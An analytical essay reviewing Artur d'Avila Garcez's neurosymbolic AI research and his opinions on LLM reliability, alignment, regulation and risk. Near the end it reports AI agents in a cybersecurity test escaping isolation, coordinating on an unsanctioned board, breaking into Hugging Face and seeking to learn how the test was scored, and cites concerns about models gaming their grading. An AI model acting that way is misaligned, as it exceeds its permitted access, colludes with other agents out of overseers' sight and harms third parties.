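By 2020 Percy and Dragicevic worked for Playtech, a gambling-software company whose models did not take gender as an input. Such a model can still use gender indirectly if other variables reveal it. In *Lessons Learned from Problem Gambling Classification* (2020), Percy, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues tested for this using data on about 22,500 players from two operators. They trained a model of the same type, on the same variables, to predict gender instead of self-exclusion. They reasoned that if this model failed, the original was unlikely to be using gender indirectly.

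It did fail, with error rates of 52.1% and 46.4%, against 53.2% and 46.9% for always guessing the largest group, and the authors concluded that indirect identification was near zero. But the largest group at both operators was "undeclared", which presumably includes both women and men. If the undeclared players at the second operator divide between women and men in the same proportion as the others, even a model that knew every player's gender could do no better than answer "undeclared" every time. The test could therefore hardly have detected indirect identification at that operator.

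The researchers also compared how well the original models worked for each gender. At the first operator, the model identified 67.0% of the women who excluded themselves and 65.3% of the men, a difference within the researchers' two-point tolerance. At the second, it identified 53.7% of the women and 46.5% of the men, a gap of 7.2 points.

To narrow the gap, they trained separate models for women, men and undeclared players, and flagged a player if any of the three models did. The system needed gender data for training but not for use. It caught 54.7% of the men and cut the gap to 4.0 points, still twice their tolerance. But among players who had not excluded themselves, false alarms rose from 1.9% to 8.1% for men and from 3.3% to 4.7% for women. They also reported that the same technique would have widened the gap at the first operator, which is good evidence against a standard fix for bias.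 Garcez and his co-authors later drew on this work for a proposal on accountability.

Murch, Kairouz and French (2025) have since taken up the question, building three models, each based on a different idea of fairness, from samples of 9,145 and 10,716 from a publicly owned Canadian gambling site. They wrote that existing research had not evaluated such models for bias, which suggests that the 2020 paper had attracted little notice. Percy and Dragicevic co-wrote *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) with Ghaharian and colleagues. Without shared test data, a figure such as 87% from one operator's records cannot be compared with another team's result.

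### Correcting an X-ray network

The radiology work comes closest to running the whole neurosymbolic cycle on a practical problem. Kwun Ho Ngan of City wrote a series of papers with Garcez and others, including researchers from Fujitsu. They presented the full loop of extraction, correction and retraining at NeSy in 2023 and published a version for radiology in *PLOS ONE* in 2024.

An image network contains many filters, each responding to some visual pattern. The method treats each filter as on or off for a given image and derives rules that predict the network's output from the filters. One rule might be that the network detects fluid around the lung when filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off. A clinician then looks at the parts of the X-rays that activate each filter. Filter 12 may respond to a shadow at the base of the lung, which is medically relevant, while filter 40 responds to lettering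 on the film. The clinician names the first and rejects the second. In the last step, called distillation, the corrected rules guide further training of a network.

High fidelity matters when the rules are extracted, because otherwise the clinician is correcting a poor description of the network. After the correction, fidelity to the original network should fall if the clinician has changed anything important, so accuracy on new X-rays becomes the main test. In the 2024 article, the researchers reported that they could remove filters with no clinical meaning without reducing the model's performance. This supports the idea that an expert can simplify a network safely, but it doesn't show that the expert improved its diagnoses. The result also depends on how the clinician interprets each filter, and a filter that responds to two patterns may get a name that fits only one.

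### Reuse of Logic Tensor Networks in 2025 and 2026

LTN is now used widely enough outside its inventors' group to show that it is a practical tool. *sLTN* (2026), an extension of the method, cites applications to medical images, music recommendation, detecting manufacturing defects and checking bids in public procurement. It also cites a version of LTN for the popular software library PyTorch.

Several recent uses concern business processes. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the "for all" formula from the worked example above to loan applications instead of cats, and adds a step that prunes the rules. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) builds on an LTN classifier to make predictions that take into account the rules a process must follow. These uses are promising because organisations often already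 have such rules in writing.

*Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026) applies Logic Tensor Networks to a network that generates data. The tests are still small-scale and use two-dimensional points and handwritten digits. The digits were judged partly by eye.

Each of these projects adapts LTN to its own purpose, so their reuse of it does not amount to independent evaluation. The original evidence is also narrow. Besides the photographs and digits, the full LTN paper used data on 200 crabs, 414 houses and the fourteen smokers and friends to illustrate what the method can express. Together, these experiments provide good evidence that correct rules help when labels are scarce or unreliable, but they do not show how LTN performs with thousands of rules or with rules that are often wrong.

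*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) makes a broader comparison but does not settle the matter. It tests two families of neurosymbolic system on different tasks because no common benchmark covers both. It leaves LTN out of its experiment on learning logical operations because LTN needs those operations specified before training.

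## Published opinions on the reliability, risks and regulation of AI

Garcez's essays and talks are about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. His experiments mostly used much smaller networks and short lists of rules, so they offer little direct evidence about LLMs, and most of what he says about LLMs is argument.

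### The third wave

In December 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) set out a general case for neurosymbolic AI in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*. They argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, produces networks that are brittle, cannot explain their answers, and need too much data and energy. *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the paper in 2023.

In a later essay, Garcez identifies the first wave of AI as the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, which had sound foundations but were inefficient. The second wave, deep learning from the 2010s, was efficient but logically unsound. The third is supposed to combine the two.

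One example in the paper is a network that has learned the function f(x) = x. If it was trained only on numbers up to 100, it may be slightly wrong at 98 and badly wrong at 10,000, whereas the formula is exact everywhere. Anyone who knows what the network computes would therefore do better to use the formula.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also separated two ways of combining networks with logic. In an integrated system the network itself carries out the logic, as in CILP. In a hybrid system, separate neural and symbolic parts pass results to each other. They admitted to a tension between the two: integration reveals more about what networks can do, but a hybrid may be the better choice for someone with a practical problem to solve.

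The paper probably gained readers because it followed a well-publicised 2019 debate between the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus, and gave newcomers a guide to twenty years of earlier work. It also introduced the one-word spelling "neurosymbolic". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025) reports a count by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland, which shows the number of academic papers on the subject rising steeply from about 2021.

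The same article quotes a prominent opponent, Richard Sutton, who thinks that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake" because methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human insight. Garcez can reply that he wants to extract rules from trained networks so that people need not write them all by hand, but this reply depends on how well the extraction works.

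### The case against ever-larger models

Garcez made his fullest case in December 2025, in *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025). He starts from the fact that an LLM feeds each token it produces back into itself, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the argument, a 100-step argument comes out right only 37% of the time.

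He therefore has little faith in chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. He calls it "misguided" in the abstract of a July 2025 talk, included in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a seminar report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues. As evidence, he cites 2024 tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which just changing the names in a problem could sharply affect a model's performance.

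The 37% figure holds only if nobody catches the mistakes. People also make mistakes in long calculations, but they go back and correct some of them. The argument therefore depends on how well a system can detect its own errors, or have something else detect them. Tests on 2024 models cannot establish that for later models.

Garcez also criticizes reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. He objects that this fixes failures case by case when language has endless exceptions, that it costs too much, and that it exposes the raters to the worst material on the internet. The harm to workers is a serious complaint, but it does not bear on whether the method works, and he gives no figures for the cost.

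His alternative is the neurosymbolic cycle, which he sums up as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". He stresses that engineers could reuse the extracted rules on other tasks and put them into a smaller network. His main example is the relation "greater than". One network is given pictures of block towers and learns which tower is taller. Another is given pairs of handwritten digits and has to learn which is larger, although nothing in the shape of a 7 shows that it is more than a 3. The same rule applies to both tasks, namely that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C.

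Ten digits make 45 pairs, but a system that has the rule needs to learn only the nine neighbouring pairs, such as "4 is greater than 3", and can work out the other 36. The rule also applies to towers taller than any in the training pictures, which is what Garcez means by extrapolation.

However, the rule cannot supply the nine facts or help if the network misreads a 7 as a 1. Garcez's claim that an approximate symbolic description "eliminates the accumulation of errors" is too strong. Applying a rule exactly adds no new error, but the rule itself may be slightly wrong. If five linked rules each hold in 97% of cases, and their exceptions are unrelated, the whole chain holds in only about 86%.

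Garcez himself concedes that extracting knowledge from networks is the main bottleneck of his approach, and says that for networks as large as LLMs it is "a daunting task, if not impossible". He proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while it is still training. He also thinks extraction may be easier from networks trained on both images and text, because each can help explain the other. Either way, his remedy would mostly apply to models built differently from the start, and he has not demonstrated a way to repair those already in use.

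D'Avila Garcez is less guarded when he writes for the public. In a June 2025 essay for The Conversation, he said that the approach "should create an AI that will never hallucinate", meaning one that never makes things up, but added that general-purpose models would need more research first. The December essay fits the evidence better, saying "there are no guarantees" that repeating the cycle will come closer to describing the real world.

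### Alignment by editing rules

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "unethical and ineffective" and propose using logic to query a trained network and then rules to correct it. Unlike the essays, this paper includes an experiment.

They studied how GoogLeNet, an image network, recognises zebras. For each of four concepts, including "stripes" and "member of the horse family", they collected 150 example pictures and 150 counterexamples. They used these to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the network's internal activity. They then combined the probes into formulas using Logic Tensor Networks. The formula "Anything horse-like with stripes is a zebra" scored 0.98 out of 1 over 3,000 pictures, so the network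 was following something close to that rule.

The rule fails for the quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, which the network classed as a zebra. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The network's agreement with this rule rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of further training. It then gave the quagga picture a "zebra" score of 0.08 and still recognised the stripes and the horse-like shape.

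This shows that a person can find a rule in a working network and change it without starting again. But they tested the result on only one picture of a quagga and don't report whether the network got worse at recognising anything else. A zebra photographed at sunset might also fail the black-and-white test.

The paper also draws on their earlier fairness work, which used data on income, credit risk and reoffending. For credit, the added rule required the network to predict default equally often, on average, for women and men in the same risk class. They report that such rules improved measures of fairness and that the networks still classified as well as before.

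Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use examples involving zebras and loan decisions, which are very different from chatbot behaviour, and leave LLMs to future research. Their central theoretical claim is that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what a network can manage. They call this a conjecture and say that a proof "should confirm the need for neurosymbolic AI".

### The RAIL principles

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026), which Garcez wrote with sixteen co-authors, argues that many successful systems are already neurosymbolic. It places systems on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). One of its examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

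| Principle | From | To | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | implicit pattern-matching | explicit formal steps | The proofs are formal, but the choice of each step is hidden in the network |
| Assurances | no requirements during training | requirements built into the design | Lean guarantees that a finished proof is correct |
| Interfacing | lists of numbers | formal logic | Users can supply intermediate results, but the system cannot explain why it suggests one |
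| Learning | fixed knowledge or data alone | data and knowledge improving each other | New intermediate results change how it represents the problem |

Chiatti and colleagues analyse LLMs that use tools in the same way. Such a model might write a short program to do a calculation and then read the result. The program makes the calculation reliable, but the model can still pick the wrong tool or misread the answer, and one such mistake can cause errors in later steps.

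*Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, has accepted the article, but no final version appears to be out yet. The abstract that d'Avila Garcez (2026) deposited in his university's repository calls RAIL "a much-needed new evaluation standard for AI". The preprint of 6 August sensibly drops that phrase from its abstract, since Chiatti and colleagues concede at the end that their treatment is only qualitative and still needs formal definitions and measurements. Two engineers could place the same system at different points on a scale, with no way to tell from the article which of them was right.

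Such a broad definition also makes the case for neurosymbolic AI hard to test. If any network that works with a program or a formal structure counts, then nearly every advance in AI will count in its favour. Specialists disagree about the boundary. Hitzler and colleagues list whether LLMs are inherently neurosymbolic as an open question. Garcez answers in the December essay that reading and writing symbols does not make an LLM neurosymbolic, but combining it with symbolic manipulation does.

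### Risk, regulation and accountability

Garcez has consistently put present harms ahead of the danger that AI might escape human control. In *AI Risk and Neurosymbolic AI*, the slides for a June 2024 talk, d'Avila Garcez (2024) separated current risks, such as bias and mass misinformation, from the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can adapt to new problems as broadly as people do. In the Conversation essay, he wrote that the main problem with LLMs was that they "continue to get things wrong", rather than a possible takeover. His example was ChatGPT's false accusation of sexual harassment against an American law professor.

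AI agents are systems that act as well as answer, for example by running code or paying for flights. d'Avila Garcez (2025) says in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, his essay for Gabbay's eightieth birthday, that agents will need guardrails even for a job as simple as organising a holiday. He is more worried about a model that runs the code it writes and then learns from the results, which he thinks could seriously endanger computer systems.

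In the same essay he says it "should be obvious" that worldwide regulation is unachievable in the current geopolitical climate. He does not oppose all public control. His 2024 slides list Marcus's recommendations to the US Senate, which include a safety review before wide release and an agency with the power to recall products. But he thinks rules achieve little unless companies also have to account for what they do.

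In June 2025, he complained that the European Union's AI Act relied heavily on companies to regulate themselves. That complaint is now partly out of date, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). His larger point still stands, however, because the Act is not a worldwide law.

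As an alternative, d'Avila Garcez recommends the "accountability ecosystem" described in *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote. In this ecosystem, four groups hold an AI team to account: the company's managers, its customers and investors, civil society, and government. No single check is enough, because the team knows more about its system than any outsider does.

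Facebook let outsiders carry out a civil rights audit between 2018 and 2020 and got a mostly hostile response. Percy and colleagues argue that the audit came too early and covered too much. They say a company should first hire experts to examine one narrow area at a time and report to its managers. Once several companies have done this, they can compare results, and an outside body can then accredit those that meet a common standard, much as Fairtrade does for suppliers.

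They worked out part of the plan for gambling, with nine guidelines for the industry and a six-step procedure for finding bias, which they illustrated with the gender-bias tests. Three of the four authors worked for Playtech, a company that would be assessed under such a scheme. That gave them practical knowledge, but also an interest in starting with audits that report to management.

The plan's main advantage is that one company can begin without waiting for governments to agree. Its weak point is the incentive, because the people an AI system harms are often not the ones who chose it, whereas a Fairtrade label works because shoppers see it and can buy something else. Percy and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that governments could later make the most effective measures compulsory. In June 2025 Garcez went further and wrote that well-designed technology might offer an alternative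 to regulation, though nothing in the gambling work supports that claim.

### Has scaling failed?

Since at least June 2024, when his slides described LLMs as "reaching a plateau", d'Avila Garcez has said that progress is levelling off. In an article for the British Computer Society, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, he said that improvements were "plateauing despite escalating costs". The December 2025 essay says that the "scale is all you need" approach "has failed".

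Test scores contradict the claim of a plateau. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. The newer model could use tools, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the rise is still too large to be consistent with a plateau.

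The meaning of "failed" is less clear. If Garcez meant that larger models had not produced AGI by the end of 2025, many researchers would agree. He could also say that the later gains did not come from size alone, since developers had added tools and let models search for longer before answering. He had already called that kind of search a step towards neurosymbolic AI. But a reader of his essays in 2025 would not have expected what happened the following year.

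Mathematics is the hardest case for Garcez's views. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). It was one of several such results that autumn. Three days after its release, Saunders (2026), a mathematician at Garcez's university, warned in *AI has solved a host of big maths problems* that these results threatened the whole field of mathematics.

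The proof is evidence against Garcez's claim that small errors inevitably make long chains of thought diverge, because a large language model did much of the reasoning. If he were right, a model should have been of little use on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

It also counts in his favour, because Lean is a symbolic system. In the December essay, eleven months before the proof, he had already described "an LLM whose outputs are checked by a symbolic proof assistant" as a neurosymbolic hybrid. Without a checker, the chain of 100 steps came out right only 37% of the time. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, the same chain ends up correct after about 101 attempted steps.

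Hybrids in general deserve the credit, though, much more than Garcez's own programme. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't involve extracting rules from Claude or using a smaller network, the parts of the cycle he has argued for most. The method also needs a problem that can be stated exactly. No program can check a medical diagnosis or a law professor's innocence the way Lean checks a proof.

### Agents and the risk of takeover

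His warning about agents has held up better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

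Garcez had warned of roughly this danger in 2025, as had many others. The incident does not show that his remedy would have worked, since nobody has tried to extract and verify rules from agents of this size. It also fits badly with his ranking of risks, because the agents worked together towards a goal that nobody had given them, which is a different problem from a hallucinating model producing false statements.

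Others now rank the risks very differently. In its November 2026 report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Forbes Australia quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

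Christiano and Hinton's forecasts could be wrong, but Garcez's reasons for setting the danger aside have weakened. In his 2024 slides, he argues that an LLM "only does one kind of thing", predicting the next token, and answers the question "Can GPT-X become AGI?" with "No". The Riemann proof showed that how a system produces its output is a poor guide to what the output can achieve.

Garcez and Hinton agree on one point, that safety has to be built into AI. Hinton has suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her baby, and Garcez replied in *AI beyond ChatGPT* that his field has long studied how to build knowledge into networks. However, the rules he and his colleagues have built in so far are about things such as zebras and credit, and nobody has yet expressed a mother's concern as a logical formula.

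Garcez and Christiano also both distrust the way models are currently trained. Garcez expects models trained this way to get things wrong. Christiano worries that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July break-in looks more like the problem Christiano describes, although an attack on one company's platform falls far short of a takeover.
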